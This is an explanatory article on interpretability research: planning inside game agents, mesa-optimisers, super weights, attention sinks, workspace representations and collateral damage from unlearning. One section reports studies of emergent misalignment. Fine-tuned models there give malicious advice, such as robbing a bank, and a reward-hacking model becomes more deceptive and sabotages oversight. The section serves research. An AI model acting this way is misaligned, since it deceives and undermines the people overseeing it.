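| The agent's own route | 94.6 | 33.7 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's route | 56.2 | 31.5 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors also sometimes diverted the agent, so the probe's results would look stronger than they are without that comparison. The gap between the probe's vectors and random ones is still large in the last layer, and the edited agent still solved the level by the inferior route, which is hard to explain as general damage. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples the researchers chose.

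### Learned optimisers with their own goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that training is an optimiser, because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. They call it the base optimiser. Training might produce a network that also runs a search, for example over moves or plans, and they call such a network a mesa-optimiser. This inner search would have its own objective, which might differ from the one used in training. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match.

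The game experiments are evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that works out future consequences internally. The Sokoban agent comes close to being a mesa-optimiser, because it seems to construct several possible routes and revise the bad ones.

The experiments don't support the further claim that such a network has a goal of its own. The Sokoban agent's plans put boxes on targets, which is what its training rewarded, and Leela's look-ahead finds winning moves. Neither team tested for an objective that differs from the training objective. Planning is also unusually useful in chess and Sokoban, so finding it there is weak evidence of how often it forms in networks trained on other tasks.

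### Insecure code and "persona" features

Unwanted behaviour can spread through a network without planning or a separate goal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which may depend more on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

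Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first checked that the effect was not limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

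Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They also produced the effect in a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a numerical reward for each answer. They suggest that so little information was enough because the model already had a representation of the broader behaviour.

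To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on part of its original training text. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested each feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

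Ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted. The most powerful one, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

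One explanation is that the original training text taught the model many characters, some of them malicious. When fine-tuning trains the model to give bad answers, strengthening a malicious character makes those answers more likely and so lowers the loss. The character's other behaviors would also grow stronger, a side effect that the loss doesn't measure, much like the goblins that spread beyond OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality.

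The toxic persona feature's activation rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, though responses to the 44 prompts showed no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, have since found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in a previously aligned model. Of a million web documents, those most closely associated with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's explanation well.

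No single feature fully explains emergent misalignment, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. None of the fine-tuned models matched the pattern of any one feature. How broadly misalignment spreads also depends on the kind of bad training. When the OpenAI team trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, the model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

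Further training could suppress the misalignment quickly. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers counted as misaligned, and training it on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, even though its broader misalignment had largely gone.

### A workspace for words the model might say

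In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a much more general unplanned function. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that language models develop a small set of internal representations that many different computations share. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set to the small part of the brain's activity that people can describe and control. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

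The researchers looked for representations of things that a model could say but might not. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to a token's vector would affect the final vectors at that token and later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 texts. They combined this average with the model's output weights to find a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving a vector in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses. They call the space formed by combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

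Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The directions carry meaningful content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

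Other abilities did not depend on these directions. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The information about the language was evidently available by another route, and the swap affected only the tasks that used the shared directions.

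They then ablated the workspace more broadly by removing the ten most active directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for the words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working. The researchers take this to mean that the model was storing intermediate results in its written text instead of the workspace.

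The team expects that the lens captures such a workspace incompletely. It has a direction only for concepts that fit into a single token. Swaps also worked much less well for small numbers than for countries, and the team can't tell whether the model handles numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a form the lens misses.

The ablated directions also varied by token, depending on what was active there, so the ablation removed the workspace's contents rather than a fixed component. The researchers suggest that a workspace forms because a shared format lets a model store an intermediate result once for many later computations to use. Like any ablation of a finished model, this one doesn't show whether a model trained without a workspace would have learned another way to reason.

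## Why can deleting one small part disable a whole model?

Emptying the shared workspace damaged some of Claude's abilities and left others almost intact. Much smaller deletions can do far more harm. In several language models, setting one weight out of billions to zero leaves the model unable to write a sensible sentence.

### One weight out of seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, and called it a super weight. (The figures here come from the paper's 2025 revision.) The weight is in the down-projection of a feed-forward block near the start of the model. The down-projection is the matrix that turns the activity of the block's neurons into an addition to the residual stream. Each weight in that matrix sets how strongly one neuron writes to one channel, meaning one entry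 of a token's residual vector.

The researchers set the super weight to zero and measured how much the model's performance dropped. For comparison, they kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Perplexity, web text | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1 |
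| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2 |

Yu and colleagues summarise this as a rise in perplexity of three orders of magnitude, though their figures for Llama-7B show increases of about 214 and 108 times. They also say that accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is roughly right. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 39.6%, and guessing would score about 25%. When the model had to predict the last word of a passage without being given options, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

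The damaged models mostly predict filler. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", an intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without its super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, deleting Llama-7B's super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times as likely.

Super weights are easy to find because of their effect on the activations. Each output of the down-projection is a sum, over all the neurons, of a neuron's activity times a weight. If one neuron is extremely active and its weight to some channel is also unusually large, their product swamps the rest of the sum:

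output in channel *j* ≈ activity of neuron *k* × weight from *k* to *j*

A researcher can therefore run the model once on any prompt, find a layer where both the inputs and the outputs of the down-projection spike, and read off *j* and *k*. Yu and colleagues deleted each weight they found this way and repeated the search until the spikes were mostly gone. They list one to six super weights for each of nine models: three sizes of Llama, two of Llama 2, two of OLMo, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini.

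### Which models collapsed

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in ten models, and five of them collapsed.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before (%) | ARC-Easy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
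| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | ∞ | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | ∞ | 80.8 | 25.1 |

In most of these models, the rise is more than a thousandfold. OLMo-7B still kept much of its ARC-Easy score. The test scores whichever of four given answers the model rates most likely, and a model can sometimes still rank answers when it can no longer write them.

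The other five models showed no measurable change. They were Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three later Llama models (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal, but they chose the weights differently in the two groups. In the models that collapsed, they deleted weights at coordinates from the earlier search for activation spikes. (They credit the coordinates for Llama-3-8B to Yu and colleagues too, although that model is missing from the published list.) In the unaffected models, they deleted the two largest weights in the down-projections. The comparison with 7,000 other large weights had already shown that size is a poor guide to importance, so the five unaffected models may have super weights that this test missed.

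Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical neurons instead of single weights. They added random noise to a model's input and used the results to rank its neurons by likely importance. They then masked the neurons one after another, in that order, until perplexity rose sharply. Masking 3 to 10 neurons was enough in all six models for which they show results: Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a version of Llama-70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

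In the three largest models, scores on seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, where random guessing would score above zero, so the models had presumably stopped giving readable answers.

Most of the critical neurons were also in down-projections, mainly in the outermost layers. Masking the first few had little effect, but perplexity jumped suddenly as more were masked. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons work as one interdependent unit. But the curve would look the same if a single neuron late in the masking order did all the damage.

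*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in models that send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. These models depend heavily on a very small number of experts to process text. Wesel (2025) suggests in a company blog post, *language models are getting harder to kill*, that newer models may be harder to disable this way. The post isn't evidence of this, but the idea is worth testing.

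### How a feed-forward block writes a massive activation

The super weight matters mainly because it helps create a massive activation, a value in the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. In Llama-7B, the massive activation first appears right after the super weight, in the same channel and at the same token regardless of the prompt. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight, the activation shrank by 75%.

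Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what happens before and after this point, mainly in Llama and Qwen models:

1. An early feed-forward block writes huge values into a few channels, usually at the first token.
2. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, whose own additions to the same channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
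3. Before each later block, normalisation turns the token's vector into nearly the same vector whatever the text.
4. Many attention heads use this constant vector as an attention sink.
5. One or a few blocks near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activation.

The first step depends on an amplifier inside the feed-forward block. Like every block, it receives a normalised copy of the residual vector. For RMSNorm, leaving aside learned scaling factors, this copy is

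RMSNorm(*h*) = √*d* · *h* / ‖*h*‖

where *d* is the number of channels and ‖*h*‖ is the length of the vector *h*. The normalised vector therefore always has length √*d*, and only its direction can vary.

In these models, each feed-forward neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and multiplies the two. For tokens that develop massive activations, the result is close to a plain product of the two sums, so it grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues found that a single direction, *s*, accounts for most of the output in the channels that spike. If *x* is the normalised input, *s* has length 1 and *θ* is the angle between them, then

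output ≈ *λ* · (*s* · *x*)² = *λ* · *d* · cos² *θ*

The constant *λ* is the strength of the amplifier. It is large partly because the down-projection contains abnormally large entries for these channels, which fits the discovery of super weights. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's feed-forward block writes the massive activation, and Yu and colleagues had already found the model's super weight in that block.

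With 4,096 channels, an input in a random direction has a cos² *θ* of 1/4,096 on average, so the output is about *λ*. An input exactly along *s* produces 4,096*λ*. The block therefore adds little at most tokens and far more at the few that line up with *s*. The channels that spike share almost the same *s*, so they all spike together.

The first token lines up with *s* because it has no earlier tokens and can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and in trained models this transformation turns the token's vector towards *s*. Sun and colleagues tested nearly every word in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and over 98% produced a massive activation. Full stops and line breaks can also produce one later in a text, because some early heads at those tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

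### How the massive activation becomes an attention sink

Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, one with a massive activation of 1,000 and the rest with values of size 1. Normalisation divides each channel by the root mean square of them all, which is √((1,000² + 4,095) / 4,096), or about 15.7. This leaves the large channel at about 64 and each ordinary channel at about 0.064.

The large channel now makes up 99.6% of the vector's squared length. Two tokens with the same spike would end up with almost identical vectors even if their other 4,095 channels had nothing in common. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations pointed in varied directions before the early feed-forward block and in nearly the same direction after it.

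An attention head computes its keys from these normalised vectors, so such a token has nearly the same key in every text. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match other keys, so the first token receives much of the attention and becomes a sink.

Sinks solve a problem in the design of attention. A head's weights must add up to 1, even at a token for which nothing earlier is relevant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a sink as an approximate "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. The sink contributes a vector close to zero to a head's output, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. They suggest that the sink lets a head ignore distant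 text when that text doesn't help predict the next word.

### What changes when the massive activation disappears

Deleting the spike from the made-up token lowers its root mean square to about 1. Normalisation then leaves the ordinary channels at about 1, some 16 times larger than the values later layers learned to process. Deleting a super weight may have a smaller effect. In Llama-7B, it removes 75% of the spike. The same reduction in the made-up token would leave a spike of 250, and the ordinary channels would be about 0.25 after normalisation, four times their usual size.

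Only a few tokens have massive activations, but heads throughout the model attend to them from every later token. When the constant key is removed, the attention that went to the sink has to go to other tokens. Heads that were adding almost nothing can then add irrelevant information at positions throughout the text. This differs from damage through shared representations because the massive activation holds almost no information about the text.

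Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested part of this chain by removing a feed-forward block's contribution to the first token alone, in the layer where the massive activation forms. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to around 100 times their length. The share of heads using the first token as a sink, previously between 85% and 100%, fell to zero. So in this trained model, the sinks depend on the massive activation.

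Some models have no such single point of failure. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one layer. Removing one layer's contribution only partly reversed a related effect, in which the vectors for different tokens collapse towards a few shared directions in the middle layers. Eliminating the effect required removing all the contributions.

Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage from deleting a super weight. Yu and colleagues deleted Llama-7B's super weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was still 721. The 42% is uncertain because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error. The super weight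 also writes to its channel at all the other tokens, and losing those contributions may cause some of the remaining damage.

### Models trained without massive activations or sinks

Each experiment above removed something from a finished model. Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, to see whether a different design would produce the same functions. The baseline was a standard Llama-style model.

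They tried two main kinds of change. One altered the normalisation, either by adding a second step after each block or by replacing it with DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each channel separately, so one huge channel can no longer shrink all the others. The other added gates to the attention heads. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector, so the model can turn the head down without a sink.

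| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| A gate for each channel of a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| A gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |

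The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are. Changing the normalisation greatly reduced the massive activations but left many sinks. Gating removed nearly all of both. None of these changes worsened perplexity.

A model that never has a massive activation can learn another way to make a sink. In the DynamicTanh model, heads still attended heavily to the first token without relying on a huge value there. The sinks disappeared in the ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues because it removed the massive activation from a model that had already learned to use it.

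Other results from the same study also show that attention sinks and very large activations can change independently. When the loss counted only predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% but the largest activation rose to 38,470, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Gates with fixed settings, which can't respond to the text, left the sink ratio above 40%. A model seems not to need sinks when it has another way to suppress a head's output at the right moment, or when it rarely has to predict from a short context.

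Explicit biases can also make massive activations unnecessary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) recounts a result from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024), in which models given learnable bias parameters for attention formed no massive activations. The biases supplied the constant that a model would otherwise have to produce itself.

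A finished Llama model depends on its massive activation because the rest of the model developed around it. But a model with a suitable design can be trained from scratch without one and predict text just as well. That comparison used perplexity, which might not reveal a difference in some particular ability. A low peak activation also doesn't prove that no single weight is critical. To establish that, researchers would have to repeat the deletion tests on models trained without massive activations.

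### Weakening a sink in a finished model

Partly weakening a sink is safer than suddenly deleting the massive activation behind it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried partial weakening in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They masked the dimensions of the massive activation's vector that the normalisation's learned scaling factors amplify most, before the vector entered the attention blocks. This made the vector less rigid without removing it.

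With no further training, average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%, and the largest gain was less than one percentage point. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are useful and that reducing their influence is better than eliminating them. The small gains are evidence that a finished model can tolerate weaker sinks and may even benefit from them. The advice against eliminating sinks makes sense for a model that already relies on them, but the gated models show that it doesn't apply to every design.

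### How a model comes to depend on particular channels

The channels that carry the massive activation are set early in training, and partly by chance. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model twice with the same design and data but different random seeds. The largest activation ended up in channel 207 in one run and channel 263 in the other. Three runs of Pythia-410m had no overlap among the three channels with the largest activations. In one of those runs, the eventual top three were already in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

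Nothing in the design makes channel 207 special, but for most of training, over tens of thousands of steps, later layers adapt to whichever channels have taken on the role. Deleting one of those channels afterwards therefore removes something the other weights depend on.

A large value in these channels also affects training in a way that can't be seen in the finished model. Every later token can attend to the sink, so error signals from all of them accumulate there. As these signals pass back through the normalisation step, they are divided by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a larger vector receives weaker signals. McClendon and colleagues checked this by removing large channels one at a time. The root mean square multiplied by the strength of the signal stayed almost constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The massive activation behaved like the other large channels, so the weakening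 depends on the size of the whole vector.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, limits the growth of massive activations. The researchers took a model near the point where its activations peaked and continued training it with and without weight decay. The typical activation kept growing without weight decay, but with it, the activation fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate decreased as usual. The peak of the massive activation also scaled roughly with 1/√(decay strength), so quadrupling the decay would about halve the peak.

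In the 51-million-parameter models, which had trained only briefly, the massive activation was one of many large channels, and removing it changed the vector's root mean square by only about 5%. In Pythia-410m, a small group of channels gradually separated from the rest, until the smallest in the group was about 17 times as large as the next channel down. A model might therefore become more dependent on a few channels as it trains, though this study didn't measure how much language ability a model would lose from each deletion at different stages.

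The rest of the network also seems sensitive to changes in its largest weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and froze everything else. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to about 25%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections, accuracy rose to 64.18%, although they ran that comparison only once. However, Yu and colleagues found that slightly increasing the super weights could improve accuracy a little. The damage in OLMo-1B may therefore come from changing many large weights separately while the weights around them stay fixed.

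### Repairing OLMo-1B with one row of weights

If a collapse is mostly due to a missing constant, the model's knowledge should still be there, and a small repair might restore its performance. A small, unreviewed experiment by an independent researcher partly supports this. The researcher deleted one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, and perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884. Given the prompt "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued with "the ocean" and began repeating itself.

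The researcher then froze the model, added a row of new numbers to the down-projection row that had contained the deleted weight, and trained only those numbers to make the model match the original's predictions. After 400 steps on a laptop processor, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in loss, and the model placed Tokyo in Japan.

The new row pointed in a very different direction from the original row (cosine similarity about 0.13) and was nearly three times as long, so it did not simply restore the old weight. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model significantly worse, so the repair was spread over many neurons.

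This was one deletion in one small model, with the original available to copy from. It suggests that deleting the weight destroyed little of the information stored in the model, since training a single row for 400 steps could hardly have restored it. It doesn't show that OLMo-1B can work without a massive activation, because the patch may have rebuilt the activation from other neurons. The patched row of the down-projection controls everything the block writes to the channel that the deleted weight fed. Measuring that channel in the repaired model would show whether the activation was rebuilt.

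## Why does removing one function damage others?

Deleting a super weight does widespread damage because the rest of the network relies on a constant that the weight helps to produce. Most functions don't play this role, but removing one still tends to cause unintended harm to other abilities. A language model that unlearns biology also gets worse at medicine and chemistry, and an image model that can no longer draw dogs struggles to draw puppies. The usual explanation is entanglement, which means that functions share representations, pathways or parameters.

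### More features than dimensions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Switching off such a neuron to stop a model recognising dates would also disturb how the model handles the other three.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can give each feature one of those. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from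 most inputs, because few are then active at once and the network's non-linear functions can filter out the faint false signals.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had only two dimensions for storing five features. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

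Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far this generalises to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since they can also form in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The cause makes little difference to someone deleting a polysemantic neuron, because the neuron serves several features either way.

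Rare features are the best candidates for superposition because they are seldom active at the same time. Unwanted functions may often be rare in the training data too. If so, they are more likely than common functions to share dimensions with other features.

### The geometry of a deletion

To remove a feature, researchers often subtract from each activation vector whatever part of it lies along the feature's direction. Let *u* be the direction they remove and *v* the direction of a feature they want to keep, both of length 1, with an angle *θ* between them. Then

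*v* after removal = *v* − (*u* · *v*) *u*

squared length left = 1 − (*u* · *v*)² = 1 − cos² *θ*

If the directions are at right angles, *v* loses nothing. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so *v* loses a quarter of its squared length. A later component that still reads the feature along *v* then receives 75% of its original signal.

Smaller overlaps look harmless. An overlap of 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, costs only 1%. But removing a whole function can mean removing many directions. If someone removes fifty mutually perpendicular directions and each has an overlap of 0.1 with *v*, the losses add up to 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, which is half the squared length. A hundred such directions would erase *v* completely. (The losses add up this simply only because the removed directions are perpendicular. Removing the same direction fifty times would still cost 1%.)

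Removing a feature does much more damage when many features share a few dimensions. Suppose five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Removing the direction of one leaves a single dimension for the other four. The two nearest features keep about 90% of their squared length, and the two farthest keep about 35%. Each near feature now also points the same way as one of the far ones, so a weak signal for one looks the same as a strong signal for the other. When two features point in exactly opposite directions, removing the direction of one also erases the other.

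Real models have thousands of dimensions, so one removal will rarely do this much harm. The arithmetic also measures only the lost signal, not the drop in performance, which depends on how later layers use the signal that remains.

### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

The geometry suggests that unlearning should do more damage in a more entangled model. Earlier studies tested this only indirectly, by varying the data or the unlearning method while keeping the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the model instead.

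They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set is the text whose content the models should later lose. It consisted of all the biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens. A second group covered closely related topics: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain set was everything else.

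To vary the entanglement, the researchers used selective gradient masking, a training method that channels what a model learns from chosen texts into a small group of its weights. They applied it during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. On all three measures used, more masking produced more separation between a model's internal vectors for biology text and those for other text. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%, so the three models with 0 to 40% masking were more entangled and the three with 60 to 100% were less entangled.

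The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds per setting. They compared the models when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows how much more unlearning damaged the fully entangled model outside biology than it damaged the least entangled models.

| Unlearning method | What it does | Extra damage to retained text | Extra damage to related topics |
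|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology text | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Pushes the weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times, with overlapping standard errors | Same ordering, with overlapping standard errors |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Scrambles activations on biology text | About 4 times | No clear ordering |

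All three methods also trained the model to preserve its performance on the retain set, but none of them protected the related topics.

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result. The fully entangled model was damaged most at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures. RMU produced the same groups, except that the model with 20% masking was damaged about as little as the least entangled ones, although its measured entanglement put it in the other group. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularisation, so the differences between them are harder to interpret.

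Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models, most obviously where functions are located. The masking channelled biology into one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward neurons out of 4,096 in each layer. A compact function might be easier to remove even if its representations overlapped just as much with those of other functions.

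The models may also have had different losses before unlearning, and the researchers measured damage from each model's own starting loss. If masking stopped a model from using biology to learn other subjects, that model would already have been worse at those subjects before unlearning, so removing biology would have done less further damage.

All six models used the same data and unlearning method, so differences in either can't explain the results. The experiment is good evidence that training affects how cleanly a subject can be unlearned, and somewhat weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason.

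### Erasing dogs from an image model

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured the entanglement of individual concepts in image models in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates pictures from written prompts. For each concept, they recorded the activations that its prompts produce in one layer and estimated what share lie close to the activations of neighbouring concepts, giving an overlap score between 0 and 1.

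They then erased five concepts, one at a time. One method they used, STEREO, trains a model to resist prompts designed to bring the concept back. They used an image classifier to score how well the edited model could still draw the concept's neighbours, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

| Erased concept | Overlap | Examples of neighbours | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace | 32.0 |
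| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | Donkey, foal, mare | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador | 1.8 |

The damage increases with each step in overlap with the erased concept, but some of that damage is part of what was requested. Labradors are dogs and mares are horses, so a model that has really lost dogs or horses should have trouble with them too. Donkeys and palaces are fairer tests of unintended damage, because someone could reasonably want to keep them while erasing horses or castles.

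The researchers added five more targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) and tested four methods on them. Average preservation again fell as overlap rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8, and they report that the correlations within each method were not individually significant. With one method in SDXL, a newer model, preservation also fell as overlap rose, from 90.9 for cat to 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but the steep decline in the table comes from one aggressive method.

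Wang and colleagues also argue that no method could avoid the trade-off. They derive the bound

*γ* ≥ *κ* (1 − *ε*) / *L*

where *κ* is the true overlap, *ε* is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and *γ* is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of other concepts. The constant *L* limits how quickly the chance of drawing something can change as the activations move. To bring that chance down from near certainty to *ε*, an edit has to move the concept's activations by at least (1 − *ε*)/*L*. If other concepts share a fraction *κ* of the same region, their activations move as well. Doubling the overlap doubles the minimum disturbance, and erasing a concept perfectly without disturbing any other is possible only when *κ* is zero.

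The bound assumes that erasing horses must move the activations of every prompt in the horse region, including a donkey prompt that happens to fall there. An edit that could distinguish the donkey prompt from horse prompts, using information elsewhere in the network, might move only the horse prompts. The damage may therefore be more avoidable than the paper's title suggests. In tests of six existing methods, erasing horses did disturb neighbouring concepts. One method moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for the neighbours and 3.1 for unrelated concepts. A more selective method might do better.

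The overlap score also depends on when the researchers measure it. For "castle", it is 0.77 at the tenth of the 50 image-generation steps but 0.27 halfway through. The ranking of concepts stays fairly stable, so the researchers rely on that rather than on the values.

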